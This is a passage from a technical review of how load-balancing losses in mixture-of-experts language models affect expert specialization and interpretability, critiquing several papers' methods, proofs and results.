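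In both pairs, though, the models also differ in their optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The models with a balancing loss were trained with AdamW and the others with Muon. The optimizer seems to affect the vectors themselves. In Trinity-Mini, the vectors did not become more alike with depth, so the router had less of a shared direction to suppress. A fair comparison would need a model trained with AdamW and a router bias. Because a router bias is also a way of balancing, that comparison still wouldn't show what happens without balancing.

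### Experts that serve every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that the same experts tend to be busy across subjects, whereas each subject would have its own busy experts if balancing worked perfectly and experts followed subjects. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, which they combined into nine domains. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the domains, and called those with the best combination of high and stable ranks a standing committee.

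| Model | Experts in the committee | Committee's share of routing weight |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 2–3 of 64 | 30–44% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 3–4 of 64 | 61–71% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3–5 of 128 | 51–67% |

The ranges cover one early, one middle and one late layer of each model. On average, two domains shared about 87% of their top experts. Question words, articles and prepositions tended to go to committee members whatever the subject, while technical terms went to many different experts.

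These figures can't describe the models' loads over ordinary text. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs 6 of 64 experts per token, so each expert would have a load of 9.4% if loads were equal. If the same four experts were chosen for nearly every token, their loads would be more than ten times that, which is hard to reconcile with training that pushes toward equal loads. The same experts probably appear so often because Wang, Xu and colleagues by default recorded the routing only at the last token of each question. Prompts for multiple-choice questions often end in the same words whatever the subject, and the router sends similar vectors to similar experts.

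Results from Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also support this interpretation. In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost identical experts while reading a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. The patterns of expert use diverged once the model began to write its answer to the question. Wang and colleagues attribute the initial similarity to the fixed format in which the model starts every answer.

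Committee members do matter where they are active. When Wang, Xu and colleagues switched off the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the layers they highlight, and over a third of the questions got no answer. They acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with switching off other experts. Removing any experts that carry most of the routing weight at the position where the answer begins would probably do serious damage.

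They suspect that balancing losses work against a natural division of labor between a central group of experts and outlying specialists. That may be true, but they only examined finished models. All three models were trained with methods meant to even out expert use, so if such central groups exist, they formed despite balancing.

### Experts that a task rarely uses

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, found that a few experts in gpt-oss and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite are used far more than the rest. When they removed the least-used 25% of experts, performance fell by more than 10%. They conclude that rarely used experts hold small, scattered pieces of knowledge that the model needs.

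An expert that is rarely used on one set of tasks may be used often on other text, so this result doesn't show that its load was low in training. If balancing kept the loads roughly equal over the whole training data, we would expect an expert with other specialties to be used rarely on a narrow task, and removing it should do little harm to that task. Since removing it does do harm, the expert seems to contribute to the task occasionally, as an expert that mixes unrelated concepts would.

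He and colleagues used the finding to design a fine-tuning method that reverses the usual purpose of router biases. The biases gradually deactivate experts that are less useful for the new task, while two experts run for every token and can absorb some of what the others had learned. On mathematics and reasoning tests, the method beat earlier fine-tuning methods by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Using experts evenly therefore doesn't seem necessary when adapting a trained model to a narrow task, although the experiment provides little evidence about training from scratch.

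### Which observations need balancing

Some of these findings would be expected in any mixture-of-experts model, while others are hard to explain without pressure toward equal loads.

| Observation | Without balancing | What balancing could add |
|---|---|---|
| An expert responds to many fine-grained features | Expected, since a layer has far fewer experts than features | Little |
| Its features fall into several broad clusters | Expected to some extent when each token goes to several experts | More clusters per expert |
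| The clusters have nothing in common | Possible, because a linear router allows it and it may reduce interference | Arbitrary additions to fill an expert's share |
| Text from one domain reaches nearly all experts about equally | Harder to explain | A direct push in this direction when the balancing scope is narrow |
| A rare concept has no expert of its own | Common, but not inevitable | Makes such an expert impossible under strictly equal loads |
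| The same few experts serve all subjects | Possible | Works against it |

The evidence against balancing is strongest for how domains spread over experts. Qiu and colleagues changed little besides the scope of balancing, and experts' domain preferences became much clearer. For rare concepts, the arithmetic argument from equal load is sound, but the evidence from language models is indirect. Balancing also has a plausible mechanism for making experts mix unrelated concepts, the problem that matters most for interpretability, but this has not been tested directly.

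Experts may also cross human categories because doing so helps the model. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis, 2025) trained a small model to reproduce sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils, with 70,000 of each. The best version that learned its own routing had seven experts and a reconstruction error of 15.7, compared with 16.6 for five experts assigned by label. Some learned experts combined sketches from different classes, which makes sense because a simple drawing of a cat's face looks much like a drawing of a human face.

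However, balancing does cause some of the mixing in this experiment. Nikolic and colleagues used a balancing loss throughout. If seven experts receive equal numbers of sketches from five equally common classes, each class can fill one expert and has some sketches left over. The leftover sketches from all five classes must go to the remaining two experts, so at least two of the seven must mix classes even if the loss has no other effect.

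### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained language models that differ only in how strongly they were balanced and then counted the unrelated concepts in each expert. Falke and colleagues came closest. They found that weakening the balancing over single sequences made experts purer. This is good evidence that balancing can cause mixing, but the evidence comes only from equally common languages and mostly from a one-layer model. Candocia and colleagues used artificial data in their experiment. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a version of OLMoE without a balancing loss, but it collapsed, so counting its experts' concepts would be of little use.

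A proper test would need several strengths of balancing between zero and the usual value, and at least two scopes. A balancing loss suits this better than a router bias, because Falke and colleagues found that changing the step size of the bias does not change the degree of balance within a certain range, and that balancing soon fails altogether outside that range.

One could then apply the cluster count of Lasy and colleagues to each model. If balancing causes much of the mixing, the count should fall from around 11 toward 6 as balancing weakens or its scope widens. If interference is the main cause, the count should hardly change, and concepts that share an expert should rarely occur in the same token in any of the models. Qiu and colleagues have already trained pairs of models that differ in little except scope, so part of this test would only require autoencoders for existing models.

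## Keeping equal load while making experts distinct

Researchers who think that load balancing makes experts too similar have mostly kept some pressure toward even use and added a way to make the experts differ, such as always-active experts, extra loss terms or conditions on the router. They usually aim to make experts distinct rather than to align them with concepts.

### Shared experts and smaller experts

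DeepSeekMoE (Dai and colleagues, 2024) changed the layer itself by splitting experts into smaller ones and adding shared experts, which process every token without the router selecting them. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 16-billion-parameter version performed about as well as LLaMA2 7B, a dense model, with about 40% of the computation.

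Splitting experts usually leaves the equal load unchanged, so it doesn't help rare concepts. Shared experts help with very common material. Suppose every token needs some work on grammar. Without shared experts, every routed expert has to learn that work, because they all receive tokens that need it. A shared expert can learn it once, which leaves the routed experts more capacity for whatever differs between tokens. The balancing method doesn't apply to the shared expert, because it receives every token by design.

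A shared expert helps less directly with a concept that covers 37% of tokens. The concept's tokens pass through the shared expert, but each must also go to $k$ routed experts, whose loads still have to be equal. If every token had only one concept, the routed experts would have to split this one exactly as before. But real tokens have several concepts, so if a shared expert handled English in general, the router could sort English text by topic, and the layer would need no English expert among the routed ones.

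Rare concepts gain little from shared experts. If a layer runs 8 of 64 experts and makes two of them shared, it then selects 6 of the remaining 62, and the equal load for each falls only from 12.5% to 9.7% of tokens.

*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without a shared expert. At 1.1 billion parameters, perplexity was 12.33 with the shared expert and 12.50 without it. The models with a shared expert also used router biases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the shared expert's effect.

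### Pushing outputs apart and weights up or down

Guo and colleagues argue that balancing sets off a feedback loop in which the balancing loss sends some tokens to unsuitable experts, so the experts learn from overlapping tokens and become alike. The prediction loss then gives the router a weaker signal for choosing between them. As a result, the balancing loss dominates the router's training, and each token's routing probabilities become more even. The first steps are plausible, but the last doesn't follow, because the balancing gradient vanishes once loads are equal.

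They keep the balancing loss and add two terms. The orthogonality term takes each pair of experts chosen for the same token and penalizes the part of one output that points along the other. The formula in the paper adds up vectors, which gives training nothing to minimize, but the appendix explains that one would normally use their squared lengths:

$$L_o = \sum_{t} \sum_{i \neq j \in K_t} \lVert E_i(x_t) \rVert^2 \cos^2\theta_{ij}$$

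where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two outputs. Training can lower this by turning the outputs toward right angles, but also by making them smaller. The variance term rewards experts whose weight differs from token to token:

$$L_v = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t} \sum_{i} (g_{t,i} - \bar g_i)^2$$

Here $g_{t,i}$ is expert $i$'s weight on token $t$, and $\bar g_i$ is its average over the batch. Suppose two experts process two tokens. If all the weights are 0.5, the term is zero. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 on the first token and the reverse on the second, the term is −0.32, although each expert's average weight is still 0.5. The weights can therefore strongly favor one expert on each token while average use stays equal.

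Guo and colleagues tested this method by fine-tuning three models of about 16 billion parameters with LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weights. They compared the method with four existing balancing methods on 11 benchmarks. The average results are as follows.

| Model | Balancing loss | Best of the other three methods | Balancing loss with both new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 24.8 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
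| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 34.5 | 36.4 | 39.5 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 44.3 | 45.2 | 48.7 |

The gains are large, but some very similar baselines also differ by large amounts. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the GShard version of the balancing loss scored 3.3 points higher than the version in the first column.

The new terms did not make the loads less even, but the loads were already far from equal with the balancing loss alone. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, maximal violation settled at 2.48 with the balancing loss, whether or not the new terms were added, compared with 6.14 when no loss encouraged balance. At 2.48, the busiest expert receives about three and a half times the average load. Removing the balancing loss gave better benchmark results than using it alone, which fits He and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning for a narrow task doesn't require even use of the experts.

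To measure specialization, Guo and colleagues labeled a set of embeddings (vectors) by expert and computed what share of each one's nearest neighbors belonged to other experts. The new terms reduced this overlap by up to 45%. They also report that routing variance rose by over 150%, to more than 0.010. However, the appendix defines routing variance by how far the experts' average probabilities are from equal:

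$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big(P_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\frac{1}{N_{\text{eff}}} - \frac{1}{N}\Big)$$

In a layer with 64 experts, a value of 0.010 would mean the effective number of experts was only 1.5. The load figures rule that out, so the reported values probably come from a different formula.

### A router with perpendicular rows

Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, replace the balancing loss with a condition on the router. They argue that when routing is nearly uniform, a small change in a token's vector can send it to a different expert, so several experts end up learning the same things. Their loss is

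$$L_{\text{orth}} = \lVert W W^\top - I \rVert_1 = \sum_{i,j} \big|\, w_i \cdot w_j - \mathbf{1}[i=j] \,\big|$$

which is zero when all the router's rows have length one and are at right angles to one another. It doesn't depend on the tokens at all. Fixing the length of the rows should make collapse less likely, because a favored expert can no longer raise its scores by growing a longer row.

The condition does not require equal loads. In the earlier example of two concepts that make up 80% and 20% of tokens, rows of length one that point along the concepts' perpendicular directions satisfy it exactly and give loads of 80% and 20%. In principle, this suits uneven concepts better than a balancing loss does. Omi and colleagues don't report how even the loads were. They count an expert as active if it processes at least one token, and report that all 32 experts were active somewhere in a validation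 set of 77 million tokens and that on average at least 99% were active in each sequence.

The name "similarity-preserving" is also too strong, because perpendicular rows preserve the angles between tokens only within the directions the rows span. The larger model has 32 rows and 1,536-dimensional vectors, so tokens that differ only in the 1,504 dimensions outside that span get identical scores.

Both models run 4 of 32 experts. In the larger model, with 3.14 billion parameters, perplexity was 8.304 with the new loss and 8.517 with the balancing loss. The new loss also reached the same quality with about 36% fewer training tokens. In the smaller model, with 627 million parameters, the new loss can also be compared with router biases.

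| Method | Scores | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | Softmax | 14.086 |
| Perpendicular rows | Softmax | 13.685 |
| Router bias | Softmax | 13.708 |
| Router bias and balancing loss | Softmax | 14.154 |
| Router bias and perpendicular rows | Softmax | 13.695 |
| Router bias | Sigmoid | 13.618 |

A plain router bias achieves 94% of the improvement, and with sigmoid scores it does better than perpendicular rows. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from removing the balancing loss rather than from the router's geometry. Omi and colleagues classify the balancing loss as a sequence-level method, so its narrow balancing scope may explain why it hurt performance.

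To measure redundancy, they run every expert on the same token and average the cosine similarity between all pairs of outputs. In the layer with the lowest value, the larger model scored 0.0241 with the balancing loss and 0.0028 with perpendicular rows. A cosine of 0.0241 corresponds to an angle of 88.6 degrees, so the experts trained with the balancing loss already had nearly perpendicular outputs, on average, in that layer.

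### Losses within and across layers

Hu and colleagues keep ordinary balancing and add two other terms. The first acts within a layer. Let $z_i$ be the activations inside expert $i$, just before its last matrix turns them into an output. For each token, the specialization loss is

$$R_{\text{sp}} = \sum_{i \neq j \in K} \cos(z_i, z_j)^2$$

summed over layers. They prove that, on a single token, the gradients of two experts' last matrices have the same cosine as the experts' activations. Both gradients contain the same error signal from the layer's output, so they differ in direction only through $z_i$ and $z_j$. Perpendicular activations therefore mean perpendicular updates.

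However, two experts with perpendicular activations can still compute the same function. Suppose two experts do the same computation, but one uses its first neuron and the other its second. Their activations are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a cosine of zero, but their outputs are identical. The order of neurons inside an expert is arbitrary, so training could in principle lower this loss by rearranging neurons.

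The second term is meant to make tokens follow consistent paths, such as Expert 3 in one layer and then Expert 5 in the next. It rewards high products of routing probabilities in adjacent layers:

$$R_{\text{cp}} = -\sum_{\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}_i} p_i^{(\ell)} \, p_j^{(\ell+1)}$$

where $\mathcal{T}_i$ contains the $k$ experts in layer $\ell+1$ with the highest products for expert $i$. For a given $i$, the factor $p_i^{(\ell)}$ is the same in every product, so these are simply the top $k$ experts of the next layer, whichever $i$ one starts from. Since the probabilities in layer $\ell$ add up to one, the formula reduces to

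$$R_{\text{cp}} = -\sum_{\ell} \sum_{j \in K^{(\ell+1)}} p_j^{(\ell+1)}$$

As written, the loss rewards a router for putting most of its probability on the experts it selects. It doesn't link any expert to an expert in another layer.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.4, 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on 30 to 50 billion tokens of web text. They also tried the two terms of Guo and colleagues. These are the perplexities without shared experts:

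| Added to the prediction loss | 0.4 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 14.01 | 12.50 | 9.68 |
| Balancing loss, orthogonality and variance | 14.27 | 12.71 | 9.84 |
| Balancing loss, specialization and coupling | 13.75 | 12.27 | 9.48 |
| Balancing loss and z-loss | 13.80 | 12.33 | 9.52 |
| Balancing loss, z-loss, specialization and coupling | 13.63 | 12.17 | 9.42 |

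The largest improvement that Hu and colleagues report, 2.7%, compares the first and last rows and so includes the effect of the z-loss. When both models use the z-loss, the new losses lower perplexity by 1.1% to 1.3%. Most of that comes from the coupling loss. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model without the z-loss, adding only the specialization loss, which makes activations less similar, lowered perplexity from 12.50 to 12.44, while adding only the coupling loss, which makes routing more confident, lowered it to 12.33.

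The orthogonality and variance terms made pretraining worse at every size. In fine-tuning they helped DeepSeek-MoE-16B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but by less than one point on average. The original experiments found gains of 8.1 and 5.0 points on different benchmarks, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Hu and colleagues' terms improved the same two models by 3.9 and 4.6 points. They also raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 92.07% to 95.73%, or six more problems out of 164.

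Molodtsov and colleagues, who divide experts into groups, also reward confident routing. One term raises the sum of a token's squared probabilities over all experts, and another lowers the same sum over the selected experts to spread use across groups. The two terms push the selected experts' probabilities in opposite directions, so the net effect depends on their relative weights. After 58 billion training tokens, their model had 5.6% lower perplexity than OLMoE and 40% better balance.

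### What the compatibility proof assumes

Hu and colleagues also try to prove that distinct experts and equal loads are compatible. Their proposition assumes top-1 routing and a batch of $B$ tokens that divides evenly among $N$ experts. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose any direction $a$.
2. Compute $a \cdot x_t$ for every token and sort the tokens by the result.
3. Cut the sorted list into $N$ blocks of $B/N$ tokens, and give each block to one expert.

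The cuts divide the space of token vectors into parallel slabs. The slabs are convex and don't overlap, and each holds the same number of tokens. The proof is correct as long as no tokens tie at a cut.

But it shows very little about specialization. With top-1 routing, no two experts ever process the same token, so the specialization loss has no pairs to compare and is always zero. The slabs also don't fit a router with perpendicular rows. The boundary between two experts is at right angles to the difference between their rows, so parallel boundaries require the ends of all the rows to lie on one line. The rows then lie in a single plane, where at most two of them can be mutually perpendicular.

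The partition also doesn't have to follow concepts. Suppose two experts split 1,000 tokens, of which 800 are code and 200 are recipes. Even if the chosen direction separates code from recipes perfectly, the cut has to leave 500 tokens on each side, so it falls among the code tokens. One expert gets 500 code tokens, and the other gets 300 code tokens and all 200 recipe tokens. Both slabs are convex and the loads are equal, but the second expert mixes two concepts. If code and recipes were equally common, the cut could fall between them. The proof also allows a direction unrelated to either concept, and then both experts could receive the same mix of 80% code and 20% recipes.

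A second proposition is that the coupling loss can reach its minimum under equal loads. The proof assigns tokens to experts in rotation, regardless of content. Guo and colleagues have a similar lemma about orthogonality and balance, but its proof assumes that the two sets of points are disjoint and equal in size. These arguments show only that experts with equal loads can receive separate sets of tokens. Whether those sets can match concepts depends on how common the concepts are.

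### Weighting experts by their losses

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, from October 2026, starts from the observation that an expert can receive its fair share of tokens and still handle them badly. It keeps the usual balancing loss and changes how much each expert's errors count in training. Each expert is first assigned a share of the prediction loss:

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t:\, i \in K_t} g_{t,i}\, \lVert E_i(x_t) \rVert \, C_t$$

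where $C_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch. A running average $\hat\ell_i$ smooths these values. The method then updates a set of emphasis weights $\mu_i$ in each layer and minimizes the weighted sum:

$$\mu \leftarrow \text{softmax}(\mu + \eta\, \hat\ell), \qquad L = \sum_i \mu_i \, \ell_i$$

The method also tries to even out the loss assigned to each expert, but that loss still depends on load because the formula divides by all the tokens in the batch, not by the tokens the expert received. Suppose two experts have the same routing weights and output sizes. One has a load of 10% and an average loss of 2, and the other has a load of 1% and an average loss of 4. Their assigned losses are proportional to 0.20 and 0.04, so the busier expert gets more emphasis even though it has a lower average loss. If a rare concept had its own small expert, this method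 would not protect it.

The emphasis may also be very small. At $\eta = 0.001$, the best setting for the smaller model, a difference of 1 between two smoothed losses changes the ratio of their weights by only about 0.1%.

In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, the method raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 66.3% to 67.7%, compared with 64.3% for a router bias. In a model with 746 million parameters, it raised the average from 54.0% to 55.2%, or to 54.5% without the balancing loss. The variation in loss between experts fell by 8.6%. When the researchers replaced each token's chosen experts with middle-ranked ones, the loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25 in the ordinary model and from 3.18 to 7.07 in the one using the method. So the method makes poor routing a little less harmful, but middle-ranked experts are still very bad substitutes.

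All of these models were trained on a standard data mix. The paper leaves highly imbalanced mixes and rare domains for future tests, and these are where equal load conflicts most with how unevenly concepts occur in the data.

### Distinct experts can still mix concepts

The two-expert layer from the start of this reference, in which one expert handled code and herbs and the other handled illnesses and electronic components, would do well on most of these measures. Its router rows, $a + b$ and $c + d$, are perpendicular, and dividing each by $\sqrt{2}$ gives them length one, so the loss of Omi and colleagues is exactly zero. The router can be arbitrarily confident, which satisfies the coupling loss. The experts' outputs can be perpendicular on every token, because handling code and herbs doesn't force one expert to resemble the other. Swapping herbs and electronic components between the experts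 would make the first expert nameable, but it wouldn't change any of these results.

Experts can produce perpendicular outputs while receiving the same tokens. If a router always selects the same two experts together, they process identical sets of tokens, but the orthogonality term can still be zero if their outputs for each token are perpendicular. Guo and colleagues note that this term gives the router no direct gradient. It changes how experts process the tokens they share, and only indirectly affects which tokens they share.

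Low redundancy is therefore a much weaker property than concept alignment. A test of alignment would have to check both that an expert's tokens share one concept and that the expert receives most of that concept's tokens.

The measurements in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, which use benchmark text grouped into six functional domains, come closest to such a test. The mutual information between experts and domains, which measures how much knowing the expert reduces uncertainty about the domain, rose by 12.9%. Mutual information can't distinguish a nameable expert from a jumbled one, since it is exactly one bit for both versions of the two-expert layer. The share of an expert's selections that came from its most common domain directly tests the first condition, although for very broad concepts, and it rose by 1.0% on average.

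## How designs built for interpretability handle balancing

Interpretability researchers need units that people can name, not just experts that differ from one another, and some have designed mixture-of-experts layers to provide them. Most of these designs still encourage even use, but several balance something other than the units meant to be interpretable, and one does no balancing.

### Balancing the parts that experts share

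In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) aimed for monosemantic experts by giving every layer 262,144 of them. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so Monet assembles each one from two parts. A layer has 512 parts of one type and 512 of another, and each of the 512 × 512 pairings is an expert. In one version, the first part turns a token's vector into neuron activations and the second turns those into an output. In the other, each part supplies half of the neurons and half of the output.

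The router scores the two types of part separately, and does so several times in parallel, once for each of $H$ heads. If head $h$ gives part $i$ the weight $g^1_{h,i}$ and part $j$ the weight $g^2_{h,j}$, then expert $(i,j)$ gets the product of the two. Monet adds two terms to the prediction loss, each with a weight of 0.001. The uniformity loss plays the role of a balancing loss:

$$L_{\text{unif}} = -\frac{1}{2H \cdot 512} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{512} \log g^1_{h,i} + \sum_{j=1}^{512} \log g^2_{h,j} \Big)$$

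It is lowest, at $\ln 512 = 6.238$, when every part gets the same weight. The ambiguity loss rewards confident routing:

$$L_{\text{amb}} = \frac{1}{2H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big[ \big(1 - \max_i g^1_{h,i}\big) + \big(1 - \max_j g^2_{h,j}\big) \Big]$$

It is zero when each head puts all its weight on one part of each type. For a single token, the two losses push the weights in opposite directions. They are compatible only if the uniformity loss averages the weights over many tokens before taking the logarithm, so that the weights for each token can concentrate on one part of each type while that part varies from token to token.

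The formula doesn't show this average, but an ablation implies it. Park and colleagues trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model with both losses at several strengths, always changing the two together.

| Weight of both losses | Uniformity loss | Ambiguity loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.433 | 0.611 | 0.505 |
| 0.0002 | 6.347 | 0.584 | 0.505 |
| 0.001 | 6.280 | 0.497 | 0.510 |
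| 0.005 | 6.262 | 0.260 | 0.502 |

In the last row, the highest-weighted part gets 74% of the weight on average, leaving 26% for the other 511. If the logarithm applied to each token separately, the uniformity loss would be above 7.5. Since it is 6.262, the weights must be averaged over tokens before the logarithm is taken. The scope of Monet's balancing remains unclear because the number of tokens averaged can't be determined from the figures.

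Benchmark scores barely change across the table. Even without either loss, the model was far from collapsing onto a few parts. By a rough calculation, it effectively used about 370 of the 512 parts, compared with about 470 at the weight Park and colleagues chose. The ablation reports only benchmark accuracy, not the experts' interpretability, and it doesn't separate the effects of even use and confident routing, so it can't show whether either one helps an expert hold a single concept.

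### Why the pairs can stay uneven

Equal use of the parts is a much weaker condition than equal use of the experts. Consider a layer with two parts of each type, and therefore four experts, with these shares of the routing weight:

| | Part B1 | Part B2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A1 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Part A2 | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Each part gets half, so the uniformity loss is at its minimum, although two experts get four times as much as the other two. Shares of 50%, 0%, 0% and 50% would also minimize it. An ordinary balancing loss on the four experts would push each toward 25%.

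In the full layer, the loss fixes the totals of 512 rows and 512 columns but lets the 262,144 individual shares vary within them. An expert's share can range from zero to 1/512 (about 0.2%), which is 512 times an equal share. Monet's balancing therefore doesn't force rare concepts to share an expert, but it still splits common ones. For example, a concept with 37% of the routing weight needs at least 189 parts of each type.

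The drawback of this freedom is that experts are not independent units. An expert for a rare concept shares its first part with 511 other experts and its second part with another 511. Pairing also activates experts that a token doesn't need. Suppose a token has two concepts, one handled by expert (A1, B1) and the other by (A2, B2). If a head divides its weight equally between the two parts of each type, all four possible pairs run with a weight of 25%, including the unrelated experts (A1, B2) and (A2, B1). Confident routing reduces this problem, which is a good reason to have the ambiguity loss. Separate heads can avoid it by handling one concept each.

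To look for specialized experts, Park and colleagues ran exam questions from 14 subjects through Monet. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice that for any other. About 32% of Monet's experts met this criterion, but none of OLMoE's did. The number of experts per subject, summed over Monet's six sets of routing decisions, ranged from 11,045 for a miscellaneous category to 118,407 for history. OLMoE has only 64 experts per layer and differs from Monet in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that Monet's milder form of balancing caused the difference.

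A version trained on code provides stronger evidence. Park and colleagues used the same criterion to find experts for six programming languages, removed one language's experts at a time, and measured the share of problems the model could solve within 100 attempts.

| Language removed | Experts removed | Change for that language (percentage points) | Average change for the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
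| Python | 57,162 | −30.6 | −1.1 |
| PHP | 53,336 | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | 81,945 | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | 48,621 | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | 64,619 | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | −9.1 | −1.4 |

The removed experts clearly mattered much more to their own language than to the others. But the test treats tens of thousands of experts as a group, so it is weak evidence of whether any one of them has a single meaning. JavaScript had three times as many experts as Python, yet losing them did much less damage, so the criterion must have missed many of the experts that handle JavaScript or included many that hardly matter.

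### Normalization in place of a balancing loss

Monet's routing builds on PEER, a layer designed for efficiency and introduced in *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024). PEER has 1,048,576 experts, each with a single neuron, and runs up to 128 of them per token. Under equal load, each expert would receive one token in 8,192, compared with one in 64 in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, so a fairly rare concept could account for all of an expert's tokens.

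PEER has no balancing loss. Its router turns the token's vector into a query and selects the experts whose keys best match it. To spread use across the experts, PEER applies batch normalization to the query, which gives each entry an average of zero and a standard deviation of one over the batch, before any learned rescaling. An ablation compared how evenly the experts were used with and without this step. It measured unevenness as the KL divergence between the experts' shares of the routing weight and equal shares, so zero means perfectly even use.

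| Experts | Unevenness without normalization | Unevenness with normalization | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 23.47 | 23.47 |
| 65,536 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 22.61 | 22.55 |
| 262,144 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 21.54 | 21.47 |
| 1,048,576 | 1.52 | 1.06 | 20.73 | 20.64 |

In the largest version, 99.8% of experts were in use without normalization and 100% with it. An unevenness of 1.06 is equivalent to 35% of the experts sharing all the work equally while the rest do nothing. This is far from equal use, but still much more even than if the experts' shares were proportional to one over rank, which would give an unevenness of about 4.5. PEER's experts therefore can't correspond one to one with concepts whose frequencies are as uneven as those of words, even though no loss pushes the experts toward equal loads. The ablation covers expert use and perplexity,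 but not what the experts respond to.

Another paper by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, suggests why normalization might replace a balancing loss. It examines load at random initialization, before any loss has had an effect. How widely a random router spreads tokens depends on how diverse their vectors are, and if the vectors are nearly alike, most tokens go to the same few experts. Subtracting what all the tokens have in common makes their vectors more diverse, so it should spread the tokens over more experts.

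Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, normalize the experts' scores directly. Their image models apply batch normalization to each expert's score. Suppose an expert scores 1 on a share $p$ of the inputs and 0 on the rest. After normalization, its scores are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \;\text{ on those inputs, and }\; -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} \;\text{ elsewhere.}$$

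For a concept that covers half the inputs, the normalized values are 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. For one that covers 1% of inputs, they are 9.95 and −0.10, so the rare concept's expert stands out on the inputs it should handle. Normalization helps every expert receive some inputs without requiring equal numbers, which suits concepts of uneven frequency better than an equal-load target does.

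### Running every expert at once

The layer designed by Oldfield and colleagues has no top-k selection. An activation function called entmax, which resembles a softmax but can produce exact zeros, turns the scores into coefficients $a_1, \dots, a_N$. Each expert is a matrix $W_n$, and the output is $\sum_n a_n W_n x$. Computing this directly would be very expensive with thousands of experts, so in one version the layer builds all the matrices from $R$ shared components:

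$$W_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{r,n}\, v_r q_r^\top, \qquad y = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} u_{r,n}\, a_n\Big)(q_r \cdot x)\, v_r$$

Here $q_r$ and $v_r$ are vectors that all experts share, and only the numbers $u_{r,n}$ are specific to expert $n$. The second formula gives the output without constructing the matrices. If the input has $I$ entries and the output has $O$, the amount of computation is proportional to $R(N + I + O)$ instead of $NIO$.

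This removes the hardware reason for balancing. Every token takes the same computation whatever its coefficients are, so no processor waits for a popular expert and no token exceeds a capacity limit. The learning reason remains but is weaker. An expert with a coefficient of zero gets no gradient for its own parameters from that token, but the shared components keep learning from all tokens, so an expert that was idle early in training can still use well-trained components later.

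Oldfield and colleagues found they needed no balancing loss. In their image models, the loads were fairly even, though some experts never had a coefficient of 0.5 or more on any training image. They did not see this as a problem, because an idle expert adds very little overhead in this design. Their language models instead use layer normalization, which standardizes the scores within each token but does not even out use across tokens, so these models had even less pressure toward balance. With 256 experts, their validation loss was 2.886 or 2.893, depending on the version, close to the dense model's 2.876. The evidence about these experts is qualitative. Some had a clear theme, such as compound adjectives or comparison operators, but others mixed several themes.

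### A test for one class per expert

For images, Oldfield and colleagues devised a measure that comes close to testing concept alignment. They fine-tuned models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then removed one expert at a time and measured the loss of accuracy on each class. If $d_c$ is the fraction of its accuracy that class $c$ loses, and $c^*$ is the class that loses most, the expert's polysemanticity is

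$$p = \sqrt{(1 - d_{c^*})^2 + \sum_{c \neq c^*} d_c^2}$$

The measure $p$ is zero only if removing the expert destroys the model's accuracy on one class and leaves all others unchanged. This means the expert must be necessary for a whole concept and for nothing else, which roughly matches the two conditions for a concept-aligned expert. If the expert is equally essential to two classes, $p$ is 1. The measure also penalizes duplication. If an expert handles a single class but other experts can take over when it is removed, so that accuracy falls by only 20%, $p$ is 0.8.

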